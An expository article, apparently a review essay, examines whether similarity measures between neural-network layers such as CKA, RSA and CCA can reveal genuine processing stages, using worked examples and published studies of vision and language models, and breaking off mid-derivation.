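# Can representational similarity measures identify genuine processing stages in neural networks?

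## What the similarity measures compute and what counts as a stage

An artificial neural network processes its input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer has many units, and each unit takes on a numerical value, its activation, for a given input. Training sets the strengths of the connections between units but does not show what each layer does, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. In a model with dozens of layers, they usually want to start with something coarser than single units. They can compare whole layers using a representational similarity measure, a number expressing how similar two layers' activations are when the network receives the same inputs.

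A heatmap of that number for every pair of layers often shows bright squares along the diagonal, where runs of neighbouring layers resemble one another. Many papers call these runs blocks or phases, and many also call them processing stages. Calling them stages is a stronger claim, because a processing stage is a part of the system that does some job of its own. Whether a table of similarities can reveal such a stage depends on what the scores measure.

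The vocabulary of stages is older in neuroscience. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, listed comparisons "between stages of processing within a given brain or model" among the uses of one such measure. In that usage, researchers first define the stages as brain areas or parts of a model, then use the measure to compare them. Inferring the stages from the similarity scores reverses this order and needs more support.

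### The representation matrix

All the measures start from a layer's representation, which the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines as a matrix of activations. To obtain this matrix, researchers run the network on a fixed set of n inputs and record the activation of every unit in the layer. The matrix X has n rows, one per input, and p columns, one per unit. If a layer's activations form a grid, as in networks that process images by sliding small filters over them, researchers flatten the grid into one row. In a language model, each token (a word or piece of a word) can have its own row.

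A second layer gives a matrix Y with the same n rows and possibly a different number of columns. The rows of X and Y correspond because they come from the same inputs, but the columns generally do not. As Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, the order of units is arbitrary, so subtracting one matrix from the other would make two layers with identical but reshuffled units look different.

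Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most of the published measures by whether they fit an explicit mapping between the units of two layers. Canonical correlation analysis and Procrustes distance fit such a mapping and score how well it fits. Representational similarity analysis and centered kernel alignment instead reduce each layer to a table of how similarly it represents each pair of inputs, then compare the tables.

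### Comparing tables: RSA and CKA

Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA) in neuroscience in 2008. To compare two layers, RSA measures how far apart the activations are for every pair of n inputs, which gives a list of n(n − 1)/2 numbers for each layer. It then correlates the two lists. The original version measures dissimilarity as one minus the Pearson correlation between two inputs' activations and compares the lists with Spearman's rank correlation. Analysts can change either measure, and squared Euclidean distance is a popular alternative for the dissimilarities. A high score means that inputs far apart in one layer tend to be far apart in the other.

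Centered kernel alignment (CKA) works with similarities instead. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, put it forward as a way to compare network layers, and it has since become one of the most popular measures in machine learning. In the usual, linear form, the analyst subtracts from every column its mean, so that each unit's activations average zero over the inputs, and then multiplies the centred matrix by its own transpose. The product XXᵀ is an n × n table. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j, which is large and positive when both inputs push the units away from their averages in the same direction. The same steps applied to Y give a second table. CKA treats each table as one long list of n² numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists:

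CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between every unit in X and every unit in Y. This equals the dot product between the two tables of inputs, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. So CKA measures both how much the layers agree about which inputs are alike and the total squared covariance between their units, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Klabunde and colleagues note that a debiased estimator becomes important when there are fewer inputs than units. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a nonlinear similarity in place of the dot product and got much the same results in most experiments.

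Without centering, a unit stuck at a large constant value would add the same large number to every entry of its layer's table, and two layers with such units would score as similar however much their other units differed.

Suppose we have four photographs, showing a car indoors, a car outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. The feature x = (−1, −1, 1, 1) records the object, and y = (−1, 1, −1, 1) records the setting. Both average zero, and their dot product is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so they are uncorrelated. If one layer's only unit holds x and another layer's only unit holds y, the numerator of CKA is zero, and so is the score.

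The next example compares the layer that holds only x with a layer of two units, one holding x and one holding y. The dot products between the layers' units are 4 and 0, so the numerator is 4² + 0² = 16. In the denominator, the x layer contributes 4. The two-unit layer contributes the size of a 2 × 2 table with 4s on its diagonal, which is √32, or about 5.66. CKA is therefore 16 / (4 × 5.66), or about 0.71. The larger layer contains everything in the smaller one plus a second feature of equal strength.

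The RSA score for the same photographs depends heavily on the final step. With squared Euclidean distances, correlating the two lists of distances gives the x and y layers a score of −0.5, while taking the cosine of the raw lists gives +0.5, even though the features are unrelated. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) traces the discrepancy with CKA to centering. If K is a layer's table of dot products, the squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. Centering the table of distances so that every row and column sums to zero removes the first two terms, because one is constant along each row and the other down each column. This leaves −2 times the centered version of K, and the factor −2 cancels in the cosine because both layers share it. RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centering and a cosine is therefore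 exactly linear CKA.

Without centering, the lowest possible RSA score is above zero. Williams gives an example with three inputs in two dimensions where CKA is 0 but the uncentered RSA score is about 1/3, the minimum for any three points in the plane. The equivalence does not cover versions of RSA that use rank correlation, which remain common. Reporting "RSA" without naming the distance and the method of final comparison therefore leaves the measure unspecified.

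### Fitting one layer to another: canonical correlation and Procrustes

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the units in X and the weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate most strongly over the inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation. CCA then finds the next best pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. The similarity score is the average of the correlations or of their squares. In the example, the x layer and the y layer score 0. The x layer and the two-unit layer score 1, because the x layer has only one direction and the two-unit layer contains it.

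CCA weights low-variance and high-variance directions equally, which makes it fragile. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that small perturbations can change the result substantially when some directions in a layer vary far more than others. Two variants try to fix this. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the lowest-variance directions, commonly keeping enough to explain 99 percent of the variance, and then runs CCA on the rest. Projection-weighted CCA averages the correlations, giving more weight to directions that contribute more to one layer's original activations. Swapping the layers can therefore change the score, as it can with ordinary linear regression from one layer's units to the other's.

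Procrustes distance allows much less freedom in the fit. The analyst may rotate or reflect one layer's cloud of points but not stretch it, and the distance is whatever mismatch remains after the best rotation:

d(X, Y)² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 · (sum of the singular values of XᵀY)

The singular values of a matrix are its stretching factors along perpendicular directions. Layers of different widths can be compared by padding the narrower one with columns of zeros. Dividing each centred layer by its overall size before computing the distance turns the distance into an angle. In the example, that angle is 90 degrees between the x layer and the y layer, and 45 degrees between either of them and the two-unit layer.

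Measures that fit one set of units to another can be closely related to measures that compare tables of similarities between inputs. Klabunde and colleagues note that the Procrustes angle, which fits units, is the arc cosine of normalized Bures similarity, which compares such tables without matching units.

### Differences that leave the score unchanged

A similarity measure treats two representations as the same if they differ only by a transformation that leaves its score unchanged. Rotating a layer's activations spreads each feature over different units but preserves all distances between the activations for different inputs. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. A general invertible linear map can also shear the activations and stretch some directions while shrinking others, as long as it doesn't collapse any direction to zero. The table combines the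 results of Kornblith and colleagues with those of Klabunde and colleagues.

| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, correlation distances | changes | same | changes |
| RSA, Euclidean distances, lists correlated | same | same | changes |
| Linear CKA | same | same | changes |
| CCA, average correlation | same | same | same |
| SVCCA | same | same | same only if the retained directions stay the same |
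| Procrustes distance | same | changes | changes |
| Procrustes angle | same | same | changes |

The last column has been the main point of dispute. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA in 2017, argued that a good measure should stay the same under every invertible linear map, because the next layer can undo the map. Multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's incoming weights by the inverse of A leaves the output unchanged.

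Kornblith and colleagues replied by proving that a measure with this property becomes uninformative once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. If n inputs occupy n linearly independent points in a space of n or more dimensions, some invertible linear map will carry them to any other linearly independent arrangement. To construct the map, they add rows to X until it is square and invertible, do the same to Y, and let A be the inverse of the enlarged X times the enlarged Y. Then XA = Y. A measure that does not change under A must give X and Y the same score against any third layer, whatever X and Y contain.

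Centred activations for the four photographs have only three independent directions, so any two layers with three linearly independent centred units have perfect canonical correlations, even if one of the layers holds random numbers. The same problem can arise in practice, because some image networks have layers with more units than there are images in the training set.

A second argument for taking scale into account comes from training. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, converges first along the directions in which the input varies most, and networks trained from different random starting points end up with similar large components. On this view, the scale of a direction carries information about the network, which a measure that ignores scale loses. Measures that ignore all differences the next layer could undo fail for wide layers. Measures such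 as CKA work for wide layers, but their scores change with some of those differences. Most similarity maps use CKA or a similar measure.

### Why high-variance directions dominate CKA

The principal components of a layer are perpendicular directions in its activation space, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th component of X (up to a constant factor), and let uᵢ be the pattern the n inputs form along that component, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same quantities for Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that

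CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

The average squared canonical correlation is the same double sum with every weight λᵢμⱼ set to 1, divided by the number of units in the narrower layer. So CKA is, in effect, CCA weighted by variance, and the weighting is steep because the variances from the two layers multiply. If a component has a hundredth of the leading component's variance in both layers, its match contributes at most a ten-thousandth as much to the numerator. Kornblith and colleagues also found that two image networks, trained separately on ten classes of object, shared about ten directions in a late layer with 64 units.

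If the setting feature in the photographs example is shrunk to a tenth of its size, the layer holds x and 0.1y. Its CKA with the layer that holds only x is 0.99995, so the setting feature barely affects the score even though it still distinguishes indoors from outdoors without error. Its CKA with the layer that holds x and y at full strength is only 0.71, although the two layers contain the same features and a later layer could remove the difference by multiplying 0.1y by ten. CCA gives that pair the maximum score of 1.

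Copying a feature has a similar effect to scaling it. A layer with two units holding x and one holding y has a CKA of 0.95 with the layer that has one of each. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that rescaling or duplicating features reweights their contributions, so layers with the same underlying features can have a linear CKA below 1.

Weighting signals by their variance seems reasonable for describing the overall shape of a layer's activations. Using that weighting to infer what a network computes assumes that smaller differences between activations matter less than larger ones, as *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) spells out. A system may represent two signals equally well and use them equally often while one has far less variance, perhaps only because of the order in which the system learned them. No similarity score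 can correct for this without separate knowledge of how much each signal matters to the computation.

The choice of measure can matter less in measured data than in a constructed example. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) scored human brain regions during scene perception with both RSA and CKA, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.91 across regions. The remaining differences were systematic. Relative to RSA, CKA raised the scores of the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, which responds to objects, and lowered those of early visual areas. The paper attributes this to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components. Switching from Pearson to Spearman correlation within RSA hardly changed the scores (the two versions correlated at 0.99).

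### From scores to a map, and from a map to segments

To make a similarity map, an analyst records every layer's representation of the same set of inputs, computes the chosen measure for every pair of layers, and arranges the scores in a square table with the layers in order along both sides. The diagonal holds each layer's score with itself. A segment is a run of consecutive layers that have high scores with one another, and it appears as a bright square on the diagonal.

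Some maps use a simpler comparison than any of the measures above. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) studies vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and update a vector for each patch, or token, from layer to layer. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, so the vectors before and after a layer share the same coordinates, and unit 7 in one layer corresponds to unit 7 in the next. Jacobs and colleagues take the cosine between a token's vector at one layer and the same token's vector at another. Unlike CKA, this score changes if a layer rotates all the token vectors together.

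The most common way to find segments is to inspect a plot of the similarities between layers by eye. *AlgoTrace* (2025) sampled every fifth layer of Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, while the model worked on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities). The correlations between the layers' dissimilarity tables showed a large group at roughly layers 10 to 25 and a smaller one at 30 to 40. The researchers used this, along with evidence that the intermediate layers separated different solution strategies, to pick layer 17 for further analysis. Visual inspection is probably good enough for choosing a layer to study. It is less reliable for locating the edges of the groups, because sampling every fifth layer can only place an edge to within five layers, and a colour scale can make a gradual change look abrupt.

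Clustering algorithms group layers without relying on the analyst's judgement, but they may group layers that are not neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern in one transformer, where the outputs of attention modules (which move information between tokens) resembled those of other attention modules more than those of the feed-forward modules between them. A search for segments must therefore be limited to consecutive layers. Many clustering methods also assume the triangle inequality, under which two things that are both close to a third cannot be very far from each other. Williams and colleagues point out that the usual scores from CKA, RSA and CCA can violate it. In the photographs example, with 1 − CKA as the distance, the x layer and the y layer are each 0.29 from the layer that holds both features, but they are 1 apart, the maximum. Grouping each of them with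 that layer would put two layers with nothing in common in the same cluster. Procrustes distance satisfies the inequality, and so does the angle obtained from a cosine such as CKA.

Jacobs and colleagues use dynamic programming, which keeps the layers in order. The analyst fixes the number of segments, k. The algorithm scores each possible segment by averaging all entries in its square of the map, then finds the division into k segments with the highest total score. It does not need to try every division, because the best division of the first j layers into k segments is the best division of some shorter initial stretch into k − 1 segments, plus one final segment. The algorithm therefore fills a table of best totals, from short stretches to long ones, stores where each final segment began, and traces the boundaries back from the last layer.

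With 10,000 images and a 12-layer version of the vision transformer DINOv2, the method cuts after layer 7 when k is 2, after layers 7 and 10 when k is 3, and after layers 4, 7 and 10 when k is 4. The cut after layer 7 appears at all three values of k, which is some evidence that similarity drops there.

But the algorithm returns k segments from any map, even one with no boundaries. If every pair of different layers in a 12-layer network scores exactly 0.9, short segments still have higher averages than long ones, because each layer scores 1 with itself. For k = 2, the algorithm would choose a cut after the first layer, which totals 1.91, over a cut in the middle, which totals 1.83. Jacobs and colleagues include a minimum segment length in the method, which limits how short the segments can get, but the algorithm would still divide a map that has no real boundary.

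### What "stage" can mean

Suppose a similarity map shows a clean square over layers 8 to 10. Calling those layers a stage may mean only that they form a segment, which is a fact about the geometry of their representations under one measure and one set of inputs.

Calling a run of layers a stage may also mean that the information one can decode from the activations changes at the edges of the run. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations to predict some property of the input. Kornblith and colleagues used probes alongside CKA similarity maps to study an image network that they lengthened by repeating its layers. Doubling the depth raised the network's accuracy from 93.9 to 94.8 percent, but at eight times the original depth it fell to 91.3 percent. In that network, CKA showed that more than half of the layers closely resembled the last, and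 probe accuracy levelled off less than halfway through. This is decent evidence that the later layers did little to refine the information about object class. It doesn't show what else those layers changed or how removing them would affect the output.

Changes in a representation's geometry need not match changes in what can be decoded from it. If one layer holds only x and the next holds x and 0.1y, the setting of the photograph (y) goes from undecodable to perfectly decodable, but CKA between the layers is 0.99995 and a similarity map would place both in one segment. If a later layer then restores y to full strength, nothing new becomes decodable, but CKA between that layer's input and output is 0.71 and the map may well show a boundary.

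In the strongest sense, which is how most readers would understand the phrase, a "processing stage" is a run of consecutive layers that carries out a distinct operation. To show this, a researcher has to change the layers and observe the effect on the output. Jacobs and colleagues state that similar representations do not guarantee equivalent function, so they tested their segments by swapping layers in DINOv2. Replacing a layer with another from the same segment preserved accuracy, but moving a layer into a different segment made the model collapse. The swaps were needed to show that the segments in that network reflect something about what the layers do.

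A similarity map alone cannot establish a processing stage because every measure in this family compares representations, the states that layers produce, rather than the operations that turn one representation into the next. Different operations can produce similar states, and repeating one operation can produce very dissimilar ones. For example, suppose six successive layers each leave x unchanged and double y, so that the strength of y after each layer is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. CKA is at least 0.98 among the first three layers, 0.96 between the last two, and 0.11 between the first and the last. When set to find two segments, the dynamic programme cuts between the fourth and fifth layers, where y becomes stronger than x. Yet swapping any two of the six layers would not change the output.

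## What layer-by-layer comparisons of trained networks show

### Image networks with and without visible stages

Vision transformers had recently begun to rival convolutional networks, the older image classifiers built from small sliding filters. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) used CKA to test whether the two represent images in the same way. The researchers made similarity maps of two ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and four vision transformers. The ResNet maps split into a lower and a higher part, which the researchers called stages, with little similarity between them. The transformer maps were nearly uniform, and even early layers resembled late ones.

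In a layer-by-layer comparison of a ResNet and a transformer, the lower half of the ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The transformer's remaining layers did not closely resemble any ResNet layers.

To explain the uniform maps, Raghu and colleagues trained new transformers, each without skip connections at one layer. Skip connections carry the residual stream past a layer. The maps of these networks had a sharp boundary at the altered layer, with very little similarity across it. Performance fell by only 4 percent when the altered layer was in the middle. So whether a map has a boundary can depend on one detail of the wiring, and the experimenters could choose where the boundary appeared. Each retrained network may have learned its own way of dividing the work around the altered layer, but the map doesn't show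 whether it did.

A uniform map can also miss a change. Vision transformers classify an image from an extra token. Raghu and colleagues found that in the first half of the network this token changed little from layer to layer while the image patches received large updates, and that in the second half the pattern reversed. The CKA maps hardly show this fairly dramatic switch.

Segments appear in many other networks, including large image classifiers. Phang, Liu and Bowman found an early and a late segment in the language models RoBERTa and ALBERT after further training on each of twelve language tasks (*Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*).

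### Layers at similar relative depth

Comparisons of many networks provide the best evidence that the order of representations is not an accident of one network. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared 24 language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave every model the same 2,048 web texts and recorded each layer's activations for the last token. At each layer, they listed the ten nearest neighbours of each text, meaning the other texts with the closest activations. The score for two layers is the average share of these neighbours that they have in common. This measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours, ignores how far apart dissimilar texts are, whereas CKA uses every pair of texts.

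For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of the Llama model and layer 40 of the Gemma model shared six, while layers 10 and 30 of the Llama model shared none. Many of the neighbours from the earlier layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. The two models, built by different companies, apparently grouped texts by the same superficial feature at corresponding depths and stopped doing so in later layers.

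For every pair of models, scores were higher near the diagonal of the map, where layers at similar relative depth are compared, than away from it. A simple t-test gave p-values of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷, but it treats the cells of a map as independent, and neighbouring cells are not. Wolfram and Schein therefore compared each map with versions scrambled in blocks of five by five cells, which keeps the local dependence but removes the diagonal pattern. The largest p-value from this comparison was about 0.005.

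The test defines "near the diagonal" loosely when the models differ a lot in depth. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one has m, layer j of the shallower model counts as near the diagonal with every layer from j to j + n − m of the deeper one. For Llama-3.1-70B, with 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, with 32, each Mistral layer counts as near the diagonal with 49 Llama layers. A significant result for that pair of models shows that their layers match in roughly the same order. The claim about proportional depth is based on a separate observation that the best-matching layers were never far from proportional positions.

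In the same pair, the early layers matched almost one to one, while a long middle stretch of the larger model corresponded to only a few Mistral layers. Wolfram and Schein suggest that every model may need its early layers to parse the input, while the middle layers may do more abstract work that small models can compress. They did not test this explanation.

How much the models agree depends on which texts are compared. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared the second-to-last layers of 16 models. RSA gave a score of about 0.53 over all pairs of texts, but only about 0.10 when they restricted the comparison to very close neighbours (half a percent of the texts). This is compatible with Wolfram and Schein's result, because corresponding layers can agree more than other layers do even when agreement is low.

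### Phases read from language models

Several recent papers go further and divide a language model's layers into named phases. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, gave 150 short prompts to GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have 12, 22 and 28 layers. They averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of a prompt and took the cosine between each layer's average and the next. They describe three phases:

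- In "encoding", the first quarter of the layers, cosines are low (0.35 to 0.55 in GPT-2), so the activations change direction quickly.
- In "elaboration", the middle half, cosines settle at 0.70 to 0.85.
- In "output preparation", the last quarter, they dip to between 0.60 and 0.70.

In a control with the same prompts and architectures but random weights, the cosines stayed above 0.92 at every layer. This means the dips in the trained networks come from training and not from the architecture alone, but we can't tell from this control what the layers do where the cosine dips.

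Pandey and colleagues also say that the boundaries are consistent across the three models. But they write the boundaries as L/4 and 3L/4, where L is the number of layers, and describe no procedure for finding them in the data. The formula puts boundaries after layers 3 and 9 in GPT-2, 5 and 16 in TinyLlama, and 7 and 21 in Qwen2.5, regardless of the cosine values. Pandey and colleagues may have chosen quarters after looking at the curves, in which case the quarters are a rough description. Either way, the positions agree because the same formula sets them in every model. The reported values support the first boundary better than the second, where the two ranges meet at 0.70. I would put limited weight on the paper's exact numbers, also because a caption for a different result refers to "mock data".

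Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, estimated the boundaries between phases from data in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families. For each layer they trained a lens, a linear correction that lets the model's output step predict the next token from that layer's activations. They kept the directions on which the correction acts most strongly and measured how well these align between neighbouring layers. The alignment rises over the early layers, stays roughly level, and falls near the end. They located the two bends by drawing a straight line across each half of the smoothed curve and finding the point where the curve is farthest from the line. On average, the three phases take up 20, 59 and 21 percent of the depth.

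The algorithm looks for one bend in each half, so it can't return one boundary, or three, or two in the same half. Lombardo and colleagues defend the choice by showing that single-peaked curves fit the profiles well and that more flexible curves do no better, but a smooth hump with no distinct phases would also pass that check. The lens's accuracy also improves steadily through all three phases, with no jump at the boundaries.

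Their results conflict in one respect with the rule of quarters, under which each extra layer should move the first boundary by 0.25 layers and the second by 0.75. Lombardo and colleagues measured 0.11 and 1.00 in Qwen2.5, and 0.26 and 0.88 in OLMo2. The opening and closing phases thus take a nearly fixed number of layers, especially in Qwen2.5, and deeper models mostly add to the middle. This fits the long middle stretch that Wolfram and Schein saw in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, a 2026 paper, likewise reports that the first and last layers of language models rotate the activations by nearly a right angle, unlike the layers in between.

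In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) offer the boldest interpretation of a similarity map. They made CKA maps with a nonlinear similarity, saw three phases (feature extraction, compression and specialization), and concluded that these are "fundamentally different computational operations". As further evidence, they estimated the linear transformation that best turns each layer's activations into the next layer's, and counted how many directions it uses substantially. This comes closer to describing an operation than a similarity score does.

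In GPT-2, the count falls from 728 to 323 between layers 2 and 3 (numbering from 0), then climbs gradually to 756 at the last layer. The drop marks a sharp first boundary, but the gradual climb makes a second one hard to place. When Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis with nonlinear features, the count stayed high throughout, so the compression that gives the middle phase its name disappeared. Their labels for the roles of GPT-2's layers, such as "Syntax Analysis", come from earlier work, much of it on a different model, BERT.

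### Several measures on the same networks

*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) applied three kinds of measure to 31 models, using texts from 30 tasks. The first measures how far the main directions of variation rotate from one layer to the next, and how sharply their path through the layers bends. The second measures how much each text's nearest neighbours overlap between adjacent layers. The third measures how closely a layer's groups of similar texts match those in the final layer.

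Embedding models turn a text into a single vector. In those built on encoders, which read a text in both directions, the sharpest bend came at 56 percent of depth on average. It came at 89 percent in those built on decoders, which read from left to right, and at 78 percent in ordinary language models. Neighbours became more stable towards the end in the decoder-based embedding models and ordinary language models, but hardly at all in the encoder-based models. The most prominent feature of even a single measure therefore appears at different depths in different model families.

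Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the measures could identify layers that a model can do without. Across five models and three tasks, they removed up to 20 percent of the layers, always keeping the first three and last three. At 20 percent, removing layers at random lowered scores by 12.1 percent on average. Removing layers that already resembled the final layer reduced the loss to 6.1 percent. The loss rose to 21.3 percent when they removed layers where the main directions barely moved or bent, and to 15.5 percent when they removed layers that preserved neighbours. This suggests that small geometric changes can matter a great deal to the output.

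Measures can also disagree about where a segment is. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* (2026) reports consistently high CKA from layers 6 to 12 of a 12-layer transformer, but the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the activations vary locally, peaks at layer 8 and drops substantially after layer 10. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports that in TabICL and TabICLv2, two models for tabular data, CKA stays high across broad ranges of layers while the cosine between the same input's activations at different layers falls. Someone using CKA would see one long segment where cosines would show steady change.

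### Where the published boundaries fall

Networks with the same number of layers are easier to compare. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) has one of the clearest maps of layer similarity, from a 12-layer language model that fills in masked text. Average CKA is 0.81 within layers 1 to 5, 0.998 within layers 6 to 12, and 0.06 between the two groups. By contrast, *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* (2026) found gradual change and no sharp boundary in three 12-layer transformers for particle physics, each trained three times. The paper calls its maps descriptive.

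*Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) used Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares two layers' tables of distances under the pairing of inputs that makes the tables agree best. In a 12-layer BERT model fine-tuned to classify reviews, clustering separated layers 1 to 8 from layers 9 to 12. The model had no major split before fine-tuning. The late layers drew apart gradually as accuracy rose, which is decent evidence that this boundary is related to learning the task.

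| Source | Networks | Measure | Boundaries (share of depth) | Basis for the boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey and colleagues | 3 language models | Cosine between neighbouring layers | 25% and 75% | Fixed formula |
| Lombardo and colleagues | 8 language models | Alignment of lens directions | About 20% and 79% | One bend in each half |
| *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* | 12-layer transformer | CKA | 33% | Lowest score between neighbours |
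| *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* | 12-layer language model | CKA | 42% | Sharp drop between neighbours |
| Gao and colleagues | Fine-tuned 12-layer BERT | Gromov-Wasserstein distance | 67% | Clustering into two groups |
| *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* | 3 physics transformers | CKA | None | Inspection of the maps |

These networks do different jobs, so there is no reason to expect their boundaries to match. But the variation among them rules out any universal number or position of boundaries in transformers. Jacobs and colleagues' vision transformer has a boundary at yet another position, after layer 7 of 12, and one proposal, based on experiments that delete and swap layers, divides language models into four stages. The two three-phase accounts at the top of the table agree better with each other, though in both, the number of boundaries was fixed in advance.

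Gao and colleagues also tested their measure on a network with known stages. They trained three transformer layers one after another, each to carry out one step of a three-step sum in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). Activations matched the first two correct intermediate answers most closely at the ends of the first and second layers, as they should. Without those answers, they had only a map of 93 recording points, 31 per layer. The map showed three groups, and they noted that this equals the number of trained steps.

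An analyst using only the map would get the number of stages right but their locations wrong. One group covers roughly points 20 to 44 and 52 to 72, and another covers points 12 to 19 and 45 to 51. The true boundaries, after points 31 and 62, both fall inside the first group. The groups recur at nearly the same places in successive layers, so they probably reflect the kind of module at each point more than the step of the sum.

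### What agreement between models would establish

The most consistent pattern among ordinary language models is that the representation changes quickly over a few layers at the start and a few at the end, and is more stable through the long middle. If further work confirmed this across many models, a layer's relative depth would help predict which texts it places close together and how much it changes its input. Researchers who had chosen a layer in one model could then use its relative depth to help choose a similar layer in another.

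One possible explanation for this regularity is that the models share a sequence of operations. Another, which assumes less, is that they share constraints. They all start from representations of individual tokens, end by predicting the next token, and learn from similar text. These constraints could lead to similar sequences of intermediate states even if the layers produce those states in different ways.

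Lombardo and colleagues report a case of this kind in Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, two model families that reach the same geometry by the first boundary. In the first phase, feed-forward updates are 2.4 to 3.2 times as large as attention updates in Qwen2.5, while the two are closer to equal in OLMo2. Since only attention moves information between tokens, the families seem to rely on the two modules to different degrees. But the size of an update is only a rough guide to its importance, and the operations might still be equivalent. Lombardo and colleagues acknowledge that their reading of the phases is correlational and propose testing it by replacing activations inside the models.

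## Mathematical reasons why similar layers need not form a stage

A network with no stages can still have a few early layers where the representation changes quickly, followed by a long stretch of similar layers, which looks like a short preparatory stage and then a long main one.

### Segments in a network that does equal work everywhere

The arithmetic is simplest when a layer's features are uncorrelated with one another. CKA, the cosine between two centred tables of input similarities, then reduces to the cosine between two lists of variances, with one entry per feature and a zero for any feature the layer lacks. (*Contravariance Theory* gives the general formula, in which overlap between features also counts.)

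Take a network of 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer writes one new feature into a direction of the residual stream that no earlier layer has used. Every feature has a variance of 1, is uncorrelated with the earlier ones and stays in the stream to the end. After layer i the stream holds i + 1 features, so its list has i + 1 ones. The lists for layers i and j, with i smaller than j, share i + 1 ones, and their lengths as vectors are √(i + 1) and √(j + 1). So

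CKA(i, j) = (i + 1) / (√(i + 1) · √(j + 1)) = √((i + 1) / (j + 1))

CKA is 0.71 between layers 0 and 1, 0.94 between layers 7 and 8, and 0.98 between layers 30 and 31. Layers 15 to 31, more than half the network, all score at least 0.71 with one another, while the first and last layers score only 0.18. A map of this network therefore shows rapid change at the start and a large bright region at the end, although every layer does the same amount of the same kind of work. The scores between adjacent layers rise because CKA depends on the new feature's share of the stream, which falls from half after layer 1 to a thirty-second after layer 31.

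Drawing squares on this map from the top left, and starting a new one whenever a score falls below 0.7, gives groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers, with two layers left over. The groups double in size because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two depths.

A segmentation algorithm that always returns k segments doesn't help, because it returns them even when the network has no stages. With k set to 2, the dynamic programme that Jacobs and colleagues used cuts a 12-layer version of this network after the first layer, although processing doesn't change there. If every segment must have at least two layers, it cuts just before the last two, where processing doesn't change either.

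The bright region also depends on the variance of the feature each layer adds. If each layer still adds one feature, but each new feature has 1.41 times the variance of the one before, the score between neighbouring layers settles at about 0.71 and the late layers no longer stand out.

Equal work doesn't explain why the published maps of several language models show a burst of change in the final layers. It also can't produce a very dark boundary. In a 12-layer network, the lowest score it allows is 0.29, between the first layer and the last, whereas the language model in *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* averages 0.06 between its two groups. A map like that shows that the geometry changes abruptly. A gradual brightening with depth is much weaker evidence, because any network that keeps adding to a running sum should show it.

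### Why small updates keep CKA near 1

The same effect appears without the tidy assumptions. In a residual network, the stream after a layer is the stream before it plus an update, Y = X + S, with all three matrices centred. Multiplying out, the table of input similarities changes from K = XXᵀ to K + E, where

E = XSᵀ + SXᵀ + SSᵀ

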